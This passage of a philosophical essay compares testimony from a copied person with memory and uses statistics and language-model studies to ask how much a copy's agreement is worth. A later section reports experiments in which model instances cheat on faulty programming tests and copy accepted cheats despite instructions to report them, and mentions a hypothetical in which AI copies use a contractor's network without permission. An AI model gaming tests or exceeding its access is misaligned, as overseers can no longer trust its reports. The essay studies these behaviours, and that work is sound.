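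Lefty's letter works in the same way. Suppose she states flatly in it that the late letters are forgeries and that the archive has misdated a photograph. She concluded the first after a week of careful study and guessed the second. Righty can't tell from the letter which statement is the guess, even if she would have made the same careless guess in Lefty's place, so she has no basis for accepting one and doubting the other.

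Barnett explains the difference between memory and testimony with a principle he calls Connection: reasons justify a belief only if the person holds it for those reasons. While the detective still remembers the clues, he believes it was Plum because of them, even when he is thinking about something else. Once he has forgotten them, he believes it because of the diary.

Some philosophers think memory is like a diary. John Pollock argued that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so someone who reaches the end of a long proof is no longer thinking about its first steps. Her reason for trusting those steps must then be that she seems to remember establishing them. If that is right, Righty's memory and Lefty's letter are both records of what someone once concluded, and they differ mainly in how reliable they are. Barnett objects that a person's reasons would then change whenever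 her attention wandered, even if she had learned and forgotten nothing. The objection is strong in the cases he focuses on, where the reasons are still in memory.

The case is less clear when the reasons are gone. In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Weatherson (2015) gives the example of remembering that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, but not the event or how he learned of it. He argues that the fact itself became part of his evidence in 2005 and still is, so he doesn't have to infer it from how things now seem to him. Like Barnett, he denies that testimony passes evidence on in this way.

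If Barnett is right, the important distinction for copies is between what was learned before the copying and what was learned after it. Lefty and Righty both inherited Pre's beliefs along with Pre's stored reasons for them, and each can keep holding those beliefs for those reasons. But Righty receives anything Lefty learned afterwards as she would a diary entry, so she needs some justification for thinking that Lefty is sincere and reliable. Barnett leaves open whether this justification has to be evidence or whether people are entitled to trust each other by default, a question on which Foley and Fricker disagree. Righty has evidence in either case, because she remembers how often Pre was right.

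### Whether Lefty's reasons come with her letter

Tyler Burge compared testimony to memory in the 1990s and drew a different lesson. He argued that a student can know a theorem a priori, meaning without relying on experience as evidence, because a teacher told her it was true. Barnett reads him as holding that a speaker can pass on her justification along with her belief if the hearer has no reason for doubt. Barnett admits that Burge wrote mainly about knowledge and was less clear about justification.

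This view is especially tempting when the informant is a copy. Lefty has good reasons for her claim about the letters, and Righty would have found those reasons convincing if she had been in the archive. It can therefore seem that Lefty's reasons justify Righty's belief too.

Barnett replies with a case similar to Two Entries. Sherlock and Clouseau tell you different things. Only Sherlock has good reasons for what he says, but you have no evidence that favours either man. If a speaker's justification passed to you with his message, you would be justified in believing only Sherlock. You ought then to believe him and suspend judgement about Clouseau's claim, which would be irrational when the two men seem equally credible to you. Righty would have to make the same distinction between Lefty's claims about the letters and the photograph.

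A defender of Burge could say that a belief can be justified even when it isn't rational from the believer's own point of view. Barnett thinks this would give up the view's main attraction, its analogy with memory. Someone who remembers a conclusion she reached for bad reasons, and still has those reasons, can look at them again and drop the conclusion, but Righty can't look at Lefty's reasons unless Lefty sends them.

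Barnett accepts that a source's reasons can affect whether the hearer has knowledge. If Lefty's guess about the photograph happens to be right, Righty may be justified in believing it, but she doesn't know it. So it matters to Righty whether Lefty's claims are well founded, even when she can't tell whether they are.

This gives Lefty a reason to explain how she reached her conclusion. If she writes that one letter mentions an engagement a month before the couple announced it, Righty can believe the letters are forgeries for that reason. Righty still has to take Lefty's word for what the letter says, but she can check the date of the announcement herself. She could also mistake familiar reasoning for good reasoning, since any argument that convinced Lefty will probably convince her too.

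### Objections from people who think rationality takes time

Podgorski is willing to grant Synchronicity, which concerns only what someone ought to believe at a given moment. He denies Hedden's claim that it rules out further requirements on how people think over time. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow, which occupies a single place at every instant and so, supposedly, never moves. An arrow moves over a stretch of time, and someone can disobey a policeman's order not to move only over a stretch of time. Podgorski thinks people can likewise be rational or irrational over a stretch of time.

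Podgorski holds that rules about rationality over time apply to processes such as reasoning. He imagines a woman who receives some evidence and begins to reason from it, but lightning strikes her halfway through and she forgets it. Elsewhere, lightning strikes a second woman and by chance leaves her brain as if she had just done the first half of that reasoning. She completes it and forms the belief. Together, the two halves form the same sequence of mental states as in someone who reasoned normally, but neither woman formed a belief in response to evidence, because there is no causal link between the halves.

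Other critics think present evidence leaves something out. Schwarz (2025) uses cases in which a person's evidence deteriorates over time to argue that rationality does not always require proportioning beliefs to evidence. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* raises a problem about conflicting evidence. Suppose it seems to Righty at noon that an ink is black and a minute later that it isn't, and she remembers the first impression. Hedden's rule appears to give her as evidence both that the ink is black and that it isn't, and she can't update on both. Hedden could reply that she remembers only that the ink seemed black at noon. But that makes her memory a record of past impressions, much like a diary, and Barnett denies that memory is like that.

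These objections do little to weaken the idea that Lefty is one informant among others. Podgorski accepts that Impartiality is well motivated. Briggs thinks that a person's earlier and later selves should fit together better than two strangers do, but that is a demand on one person's reasoning over time. On Podgorski's account, such demands depend on causal links between mental states, which run from Pre to Lefty and from Pre to Righty. If Lefty abandoned one of Pre's beliefs for no reason, she may have reasoned badly, but it doesn't follow that Righty has to agree with Lefty, since only letters pass between them after the split.

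### When two streams merge

In a thought experiment, Parfit divides his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam. Each half has to read the other's answer off the page, so that answer is testimony, as it would not be if it arrived as a memory. Parfit thinks it implausible that such a short division involves more than one person. If he is right, a person can receive testimony from himself, and a message does not become a memory just because the sender and the recipient are the same person.

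Parfit thinks that once his mind reunites, his apparent memories of both calculations would be correct. If Barnett's account applies to these memories, merging changes what justifies his belief. While his mind was divided, he could accept the other half's answer because he saw it on the page and knew he was good at physics. After it reunites, he accepts that answer because of the calculation itself.

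Merging can leave him with a less justified belief. Suppose one half of his mind divided by the wrong number. If the other half had seen only the answer, it could have been justified in accepting that answer, because it had good reason to trust his arithmetic. After the merger, the bad step is one of his own reasons, so a belief that depends on it is unjustified. But he can now also go back over the steps and may find the mistake.

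Suppose, then, that the machine could add Lefty's memories of the week to Righty's. Barnett's discussion of Otto, a man with severe memory loss, suggests how to think about this. Otto writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, including the address of a museum and who told him. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that such a notebook can be part of a person's mind, so that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. Barnett is sceptical but accepts that, if they are right, Otto's belief is justified by what his source told him, which the notebook only preserves, as memory would. Similarly, if Lefty's memories became as available to Righty as her own and just as much a part of her thinking, her reasons for believing that the letters are forgeries could include what Lefty saw in the archive.

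Righty would then have much less need to ask whether Lefty was sincere, because she would probably remember any plan Lefty had made to deceive her. But she would know that a machine had put the memories there, so she could not take them at face value. The traveller in the philosophers' story of Shangri-La is in a similar position, because he knows that his memory of the journey may be a replacement. Righty would need evidence that the machine had transferred Lefty's memories of the week without changing them.

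## The view that a copy's agreement adds little

Suppose Lefty and Righty both study a photograph of the same late letter and decide it is a forgery. Righty may trust Lefty as much as herself and still not know how much surer their agreement should make her. On a third view, it should make her hardly any surer, because anything that misled her probably misled Lefty too.

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known illustration of the problem in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A man isn't sure when his train leaves, so he pictures the timetable page from memory. Wittgenstein says this can confirm the time only if the man remembers the page correctly. If nothing could test his memory of the page, relying on it would be like buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

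Wittgenstein used the example of buying several copies of the same newspaper to check a story when he asked whether someone could check her use of a private word for a sensation against her memory alone. The comparison also fits copied minds. Two copies of a newspaper agree whether or not the story is true, because they came off the same press. A second copy can help if a smudge makes it hard to tell whether the first says 3.10 or 8.10, but no number of copies will reveal that the reporter got the time wrong.

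Hedden thinks that learning that two reports came from the same person weakens them as evidence, because it shows that they probably have a common cause. The same can happen with two different people. If Alice tells you something and Bob then tells you the same, Bob's word counts for less once you learn that he believes it because Alice told him.

A common cause weakens agreement when it would have made both parties agree even if they were wrong. A mistake about the capitals that both duplicates got from Pre would be one such cause. But two witnesses to a car crash agree because they both saw it, and this common cause is why their agreement is worth something.

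### What agreement is worth in numbers

Suppose that half of all disputed letters are forgeries, and that Righty correctly judges 80% of the forgeries and 80% of the genuine letters. When she calls a letter a forgery, the odds that she is right are four to one. She then asks a rival biographer, who is just as accurate and whose mistakes are independent of hers. If he agrees, his agreement multiplies the odds by four again, to sixteen to one, so her confidence should rise from 80% to 94%.

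Now suppose she asks Lefty instead. Nine times in ten, Lefty gives the same answer as Righty for reasons they share. The other time she judges independently, with the usual 80% chance of being right. If the letter is forged, and Righty is therefore right, the chance that Lefty agrees is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98

If the letter is genuine, and Righty is therefore wrong, it is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

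Lefty's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.92, or about 1.07. They go from 4 to about 4.26, so Righty should now be 81% sure.

An independent adviser who was right only 52% of the time would have helped about as much. One who was right 60% of the time would have raised Righty's confidence to 86%. So once Righty has formed her own opinion, she may learn more from a mediocre outsider than from an excellent copy, but before then she should ask the copy.

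Hearing from more copies doesn't necessarily help. Suppose there is a 90% chance that shared reasons determine the verdicts of all thirty copies, and a 10% chance that the copies judge independently. If all thirty call the letter a forgery, Righty should be only about 80% sure, slightly less than if she had heard from two. Thirty independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would all be right about only one letter in 800, so unanimous copies almost certainly share their reasons.

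There is a simple formula for advisers who estimate a quantity, such as the year in which someone wrote a letter. Suppose N advisers are equally accurate and don't lean towards dates that are too early or too late on average. Each adviser's error has variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

(v/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

The average of M independent advisers would have an error with variance v/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the group is worth:

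M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to language models. It reports correlations of about 0.9 between answers from the same model. Thirty advisers count as thirty if the correlation r is 0 and as one if r is 1. At r = 0.9, they count as 30/27.1, or about 1.1. A thousand would also count as about 1.1, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

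The correlation can be high even if the copies never speak to each other. Lefty and Righty could work in separate cities and still misdate the same letters by similar amounts.

### People who answer the same question twice

Nobody can measure r for copied people, but psychologists have asked people the same question twice to see whether their errors cancel out. In the best-known experiment (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked everyone for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports a repeat of the experiment with psychology students in Leuven. The table gives the mean squared error in both studies, where lower is better.

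| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Repeat, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Repeat, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In every row, the second guess was worse than the first, but the average of the two was better than either. If people had looked up the answers in between, their second guesses would have been better, so cheating doesn't explain the gain. In the original experiment, averaging reduced the error of the first guess by about 8% with no delay and 18% after three weeks. The repeat found reductions of 8% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Averaging two of one's own guesses therefore seems to help a little, but it is less certain that waiting increases the benefit.

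Averaging helps most when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose a letter dates from 1890. If the guesses are 1900 and 1910, their average is 15 years out, the same as the expected error from picking one of them at random. If the guesses are 1900 and 1870, their average is five years out.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make people's second guesses less like their first. They asked 101 students in Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events twice. About half just guessed again. The rest had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and consider whether it was too high or too low before making a new one. Averaging each student's two guesses reduced the error of the first guess by 0.3% for those who just guessed again and by 4.1% for those who followed the instructions. Averaging the second group's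 first guesses with another student's instead reduced the error by 7.1%.

Later experiments weaken the evidence that those instructions help. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 people to estimate quantities such as the lifespans and brain weights of animals. Across all participants, the instructions were hardly better than letting people guess again however they liked. The instructions were better when the analysis left out the fifth of people who gained most and the fifth who gained least, as Herzog and Hertwig had done. Asking someone else worked better than guessing again under every set of instructions, though the size of the advantage varied. Another person's guess gave the better average in about 50% of comparisons and one's own second guess in about 43%, with the rest tied.

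The wording of the request can also matter. In nine studies with 8,465 people, Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, asked some participants to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before they guessed again. This made their second guess more likely to be more extreme in the same direction as the first. For most questions, this reduced and sometimes reversed the benefit of averaging the two guesses, though it helped when the right answer was extreme. If copies react in the same way, Righty should ask Lefty when the letter was written rather than whether 1890 is too early or too late.

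### How many people one person is worth

In the largest study, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses from three years of a contest at a Dutch casino chain. The chain offered €100,000 for the closest guess at how many objects were in a container. The researchers divided each error into a part common to all players, a part peculiar to the player and a part that changed from guess to guess. Averaging one player's guesses can remove only the last part, while averaging different players' guesses also removes the part peculiar to each player.

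The part of the error peculiar to each player had about twice the variance of the part that changed from guess to guess. Leaving aside the error common to everyone, the correlation between one player's errors was therefore about two-thirds. By the formula's limit of 1/r, an unlimited number of guesses from one player is worth about 1.5 guesses from different players. Players also got better as they went along, and including that improvement raises the figure to between about 1.6 and 2.1.

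Guesses from other players didn't remove every error either. In 2015 the geometric mean of all the guesses was 86% too high, so even a very large crowd can be wrong together. The rival biographer whose mistakes are unrelated to Righty's is an idealisation, since a real rival may have learned about the man's capitals from the same textbook as Righty.

The casino data also suggest that delay helps. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when the player entered them together and about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. Averaging reduced the squared error by 16–18% for guesses entered together and by about 30% for guesses more than five weeks apart. But players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

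Deciding whether a letter is forged is more like deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) gave 113 people an 80-pair test of this kind three times in one session. People got 81.8% right the first time. Combining each person's three answers raised this to 84.0%, and combining answers from three different people raised it to 88.5%. Another 83 people took the tests a week apart, and the delay produced no clear extra benefit.

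The combined answers were better because people were inconsistent. They changed their minds about 21% of the pairs that showed the same person and 36% of those that didn't. When they did, they were more likely to be right twice out of three times than only once. They were wrong all three times on fewer than 10% of the pairs, and combining their answers could not help on those.

During the single session, people became increasingly inclined to say that two faces matched. When the faces belonged to different people, participants' combined answers were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 78.7% on the first attempt. Asking a tired examiner three times could therefore let more forgeries through than asking her once.

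### What repeated guesses can show about a copy

A person who answers twice brings the same training and blind spots to both answers, as two copies would, so the experiments give some reason to expect that copies would share many of their errors but not all. The correlation of 0.9 in the worked example may be too high for some tasks. If the correlation were two-thirds, as it was for the casino players, two copies would count as 1.2 advisers and thirty as nearly 1.5.

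For experts it may not be too high. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, briefly showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Averaging an untrained person's own answers helped. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate, but each person's answers were so similar that averaging them no longer helped. Averaging different people's answers still did. If training in manuscripts has the same effect, then the better Pre was at her job, the more Righty's verdict is worth and the less Lefty's agreement adds.

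A person who answers twice may remember her first answer and stick close to it, whereas Lefty can't remember Righty's answer unless Righty has sent it. That should make copies more independent than one person answering twice. But Vul and Pashler required people to change their answers, and copies who were free to answer as they liked might agree more often.

Two exact copies who wake in identical rooms might even make the same careless mistake. If Pre was exhausted when she stepped into the machine, both duplicates start out exhausted. Copies who answer straight away could therefore share errors that would look random in one person over several weeks. Lefty and Righty have spent a week in different cities, so they are less likely to share such errors.

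None of these experiments gave people new evidence between guesses, so they can suggest only how much a copy would add by thinking about the same question again. A copy who had spent a week in an archive could add a good deal more, because she would have separate experience to draw on.

### What a copy can still add

Someone who wants to rely on copies can accept the newspaper argument but reply that it covers only one use of a second opinion. Suppose Righty's mistakes are all random slips, such as misreading a 7 as a 1. If three copies each independently slip on 20% of the letters, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If their mistakes all come from shared beliefs, the vote will be right 80% of the time, the same as one copy.

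Righty should therefore choose which tasks Lefty checks. Lefty is well suited to proofreading a transcription or redoing a sum, because most mistakes in those tasks are slips. Righty still needs an outsider to check the capitals.

Copies can also divide the work. Righty and Lefty can each read twenty of forty letters and finish in half the time, without having to agree about anything. The expected number of mistakes is the same as if Righty had shared the work with an equally good stranger. But mistakes are more likely to occur in both halves together, because a false belief about the capitals would affect all forty letters, while the stranger might have got his twenty right.

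Finally, Lefty can find evidence that Righty doesn't have. Suppose Lefty has the ink on one of the letters tested, and the laboratory finds a pigment that nobody made until after the supposed author's death. Pre's beliefs about capitals didn't affect the pigment, so Righty can give the result nearly as much weight as if the rival biographer had reported it. Righty should be more careful if Lefty has found another letter and thinks its capitals look wrong. The letter is new evidence, but Lefty has judged it using the same belief that may have misled them both about the first one.

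## What tests on copies of language models show

Researchers can run one language model thousands of times from the same starting point. This lets them do something very similar to a test nobody can run on Lefty and Righty, which is to have both date the same five hundred letters and then count the mistakes they share.

### In what sense sessions are copies

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that its developer sets during training. To write a reply, a computer uses the parameters and the text so far, called the context, to calculate a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. An instance is one running session with its own context.

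Two instances with the same context are exact copies, because their shared parameters give each possible next word the same probability. They may still write different replies, since each draws its words separately at random. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick a word other than the most likely one. Once the replies differ by a word, the contexts differ too, and the instances can diverge further.

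If Pre were a language model, her parameters would contain everything she knew when she stepped into the machine, and Lefty's context would contain her week in the archive. But Lefty's week changes her brain, whereas a session normally leaves the parameters unchanged, so each new session starts from the same point, much as Shulman's emulations return to a saved state. Instances can also share experience more easily than Lefty and Righty can. If they were instances, someone could paste Lefty's whole session into Righty's context, and Righty would continue from the same words as Lefty. That is closer to Parfit's reunited mind than to a letter.

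A model's name can refer to its parameters, to one session, to the character that the developer trained it to play, or to a whole series of models, so what counts as one model isn't always obvious. A user can tell two sessions with the same parameters to play different characters, and a new version can have different parameters but keep the old character.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, ask whether the law should treat copies of an AI as one agent or many. In their example, an assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and some AI ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. They want the law to group AIs by their goals, because a penalty deters only if it sets back the goals of the agent it falls on. Someone taking advice from the copies instead needs to know whether they share mistakes, since eighteen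 instances with the same goal could make unrelated mistakes or all make the same one.

### Thirty answers from one model

The correlation of about 0.9 between answers from the same model comes from a test in which Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 models Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates of things like how much coffee the people at a conference drank. The models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions, in teams of 2 to 30 instances that all had the same prompt and couldn't see each other's answers.

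Depending on the model, a single instance got the right order of magnitude on 12–34% of the questions and was wrong by a factor of more than 100 on 30–63%. If the errors on each question had been independent and as likely to be too high as too low, a team of thirty would have reduced the average error by 74–79%. Real teams of thirty reduced it by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most.

The instances were wrong on the same questions even though they didn't influence each other. For each question, Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how far each answer was from the model's own average answer. Between teammates, these differences had a correlation of between −0.01 and 0.03, so the answers to each question were independent.

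To see how both can be true, suppose an archive holds 1,000 letters and the model's guesses scatter around 100,000. One instance guesses 80,000 and another guesses 120,000. Knowing that the first guess was below the model's usual guess doesn't help you predict whether the second was. But if you learn that the first was 80 times too high, you can confidently expect the second to be far too high as well.

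Fortuna and Bertalanič write an instance's error as

μ + c + u

where μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the further error that every instance tends to make on this question, and u changes from one answer to the next. If c has variance A across questions and u has average variance B, the average of N answers has an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N

A larger team reduces only the last term. The correlation across questions is A/(A + B), and its median across the 15 models was 0.906.

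At that correlation, thirty answers should remove about 9% of the variance. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 1.7%, which refers to the average size of the error, not its square. As with the guesses about the letter from 1890, a team reduces its average error only on questions where its guesses fall on both sides of the truth.

All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. That tendency explained only about 17% of the shared variance, and mistakes in the answer key didn't explain much either. Most of the shared error was therefore specific to each question, like Pre's mistake about the capitals, and a general correction for guessing too high or too low didn't remove it.

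### Debate between instances

Fortuna and Bertalanič also gave the instances two further rounds to see their teammates' answers and reasons and revise their own. In teams of five, disagreement fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five instances ended up giving the same number on at least half of the questions. The error they shared fell by a median of only 0.9%. Averaging and debate together reduced the error by 2.1% compared with a single instance, but required fifteen responses per question instead of one.

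Even that small gain may owe nothing to the discussion. In a second set of tests, instances that reread only their own answers improved at least as much as those that saw their teammates' answers. But rereading alone made the answers more spread out, whereas seeing teammates' answers brought them together. Someone who saw only the final round of a debate could easily mistake this agreement for a sign that the instances had found the answer. (A programming fault showed some instances a wrong number for a teammate's answer, but leaving out the affected teams made little difference.)

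Making the instances less alike didn't help much either. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made answers from four of the models about four times as spread out, but changed team error by about 1% at most. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with single-model teams. But none of the 4,928 combinations that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team made up only of copies of the most accurate model.

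Two results bear on HCH, where copies divide a question into smaller ones. When instances listed the quantities to multiply and left the multiplication to a calculator, their estimates got much worse. The errors came from the choice of quantities, and multiplying several wrong numbers can produce a larger error than a single wrong guess. Giving each instance its own template for breaking down the question reduced error by 4.6%, but this was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of methods tested. A real HCH tree would give each piece to a fresh copy and ask others to check it, which neither method did.

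These results come from small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, that answered without extended reasoning. Stronger models can search for evidence and work on a problem for hours. Rough estimates are also hard to check, so an instance with the right answer can't easily convince the others, though it might if the answer were a proof or a working program. Teams did better where more of the error was scatter. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the correlation was 0.763, and one model reduced its error by 21.7% with a team of thirty.

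### Copies compared with other models

Asking different models helps only modestly. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's test, the errors in answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591. At that correlation, thirty answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.10 for thirty instances of the same model.

Models also share mistakes on questions with fixed answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers 71 models' answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company.

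Part of this agreement could come from the questions, since some wrong answers are easy to mistake for the right one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore tested 38 models and compared each pair's agreement with how often the other models gave the same wrong answers. They also used a file-compression program to measure how similar the models' writing was. If two replies compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone, they have many patterns in common.

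The pairs with the least similar writing shared about half as many failures beyond chance as the pairs with the most similar writing. The link between similar writing and shared failures was modest once Tieman and Markou controlled for ability and similarity in meaning. It still suggests that Righty could look for a more independent adviser by comparing how people write before she knows who is right about the letters.

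In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied models as judges that decide which of two replies is better. They made ten judges by giving each of five small models two styles of prompt. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right far more often, on about 92% of pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

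Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation, 0.77, when three older models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. That figure is harder to interpret because Spiro measured each error by subtracting the outcome, scored as 0 or 1, from the forecast. Two forecasters who always said 50% would then have perfectly correlated errors, even if the events were as unpredictable as coin tosses.

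The last column of the table uses Kish's formula to turn each correlation into a number of independent advisers.

| Advisers | Task | Error correlation | Worth in independent advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty instances of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Thirty answers from different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Estimates | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Ten judges from five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better reply | 0.21 | 3.5 |
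| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better reply | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three older models (Spiro) | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The low correlation among the ten small judges is little reason to use them. They were right on only 63% of pairs, when chance would give 50%, and judges that often err at random will have weakly correlated errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five of the small judges to six leading models, the equivalent number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, but the three leading models did better without the small judges, at 93.3%.

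Two of the ten judges were made from the same model with different prompts. On one set of replies, their errors were slightly less correlated than those of judges made from different models. On another set they were more correlated, as one would expect. Sharing parameters therefore doesn't determine how correlated two advisers' errors will be, since changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. Tieman and Markou likewise suggest comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory, tools and past exchanges.

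### Whether models favour their own answers

Kim and colleagues found one reason to expect Lefty to be generous when reviewing a chapter for Righty. A model judge that grades other models against its own answers will accept a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A copy that always gave the same answers as the judge would get full marks.

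In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight recent models favour their own answers. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question with no names attached. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The difference ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places across models. The quality of a model's answers can't alone explain this difference, because every model ranked the same answers.

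Adding the models' names made the difference slightly smaller, so the judges didn't need a label to favour their own work. They may have preferred familiar ways of writing or arguing. But Ansari and colleagues compared the judges only with each other, not with doctors, so a judge that was the only one to praise its own answer could sometimes have been right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends comparing a judge's scores with separate judgements of quality for this reason. Not all models favour themselves on every test. In *UDA* (2025), some judges overrated their own answers by up to 90% relative to other judges, and others underrated them by up to 38%.

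Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having models judge selections instead of written answers. The favouritism disappeared when the sources were hidden and returned when the researchers added labels. Whether or not the labels were true, judges gave higher scores to selections marked as their own and lower scores to selections marked as someone else's.

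If Righty is like these judges, she could overrate Lefty's work because it reads like her own, or because Lefty's name is on it. Hiding the name would prevent only the second mistake.

### How cheating spreads between copies

Copies can also lead each other into bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave instances programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test, and instructed them to report such problems and not to write code just to get past a test. In the first 14 of the 17 experiments, every instance ran the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the teammates were copies.

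When instances worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 instances, where no work was marked as accepted, the cheating rate was 44% among instances with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

Adding a reviewer didn't stop the cheating from spreading. Vaid had another instance of the same model check each program, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 instances that then saw the cheat also cheated. The reviewer and the instances that cheated had the same parameters, which shows how much an instance's role can change what it does.

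A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came in time. After the same warning, 20% of instances cheated when the file didn't mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.

Vaid didn't compare teammates that ran the same model with teammates that ran a different one, so these results don't show that the instances followed their teammates because they were copies. Other models also cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. A single example raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The danger in a team of copies is that if one member is easily influenced, they all are, and none is likely to resist.

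Instances also gave no special weight to their own past work. They copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it was labeled in the file as a teammate's, but in 72 of 84 when the same code was labeled as their own earlier attempt. This fits poorly with the idea that trust in others starts from trust in oneself, although copying a program is not the same as believing what someone says.

Vaid's experiments also give some idea of how differently copies can behave in different contexts. When instances that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty file, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of instances that had started with an empty file. When fresh instances took over with only the first instances' notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect disappeared without the old conversation.

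That supports Shulman's idea of replacing copies before they drift, but it also shows a weakness in his plan to test some copies and trust the rest. Someone who tested gpt-5.6-luna only on its own would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and might have trusted it in a team. But in a team, one accepted example of cheating was enough to make nearly every copy cheat.

### From language models to other minds

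Copied people might share less error than instances do. As a rough comparison, a single casino player's errors had a correlation of about two-thirds with each other, leaving aside the error common to everyone.

Fortuna and Bertalanič's two correlations allow a similar calculation for models, if the models' errors are of roughly similar size. About 59% of the variance is common to different models, 32% is peculiar to one model and 9% changes from answer to answer. Leaving aside the common part, the share peculiar to the model is

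(0.906 − 0.591) / (1 − 0.591) = 0.77

By this measure, the models repeated errors specific to them only a little more than the players did. Much of the correlation of 0.906 comes from mistakes that other models also make. But the tasks were very different, so the two figures could be close by coincidence.

It is also unclear why models make the same mistakes. They may have learned from similar text, or the questions may mislead anyone who tries to answer them. The cause would matter to Righty. If she and Lefty make a mistake because of how Pre learned her trade, someone with another teacher could correct them, but if the letters are misleading, the rival biographer will probably misread them too.

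Most importantly, the instances, like the people who guessed twice, had no separate evidence. A test closer to Lefty's week in the archive would give each instance different documents about the same question and measure how much of the shared error remained. Fortuna and Bertalanič mention looking up facts about each question as a method they have not yet tried.

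## What follows when copies disagree

Copies share many of their mistakes, so they should disagree less often than unrelated minds. When they do disagree, the receiver can learn more from it.

Suppose Righty thinks the late letters are genuine and the rival biographer thinks they are forgeries. The two may start from different assumptions about what makes a document suspicious. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two doctors who have studied the same patient. One is 65% sure of the simpler of two diagnoses, and the other is 65% sure of the one that fits the data slightly better. After talking, they find that one cares more about simplicity and the other more about fit, so more discussion may not settle their disagreement.

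If the machine copied Pre faithfully, Righty and Lefty both started with Pre's standards, so Righty can rule out a difference in starting standards when they disagree. The remaining explanations are that they have different evidence, one of them made a random slip, or one of them has changed since the copying.

In *Agree with Yesterday's Duplicate* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines a person and her day-old duplicate who have spent the day reading opposite sides of a controversy. He thinks they would be unjustified in disagreeing, because each can see that she would probably hold the other's view if she had read the other's material.

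### Aumann's theorem

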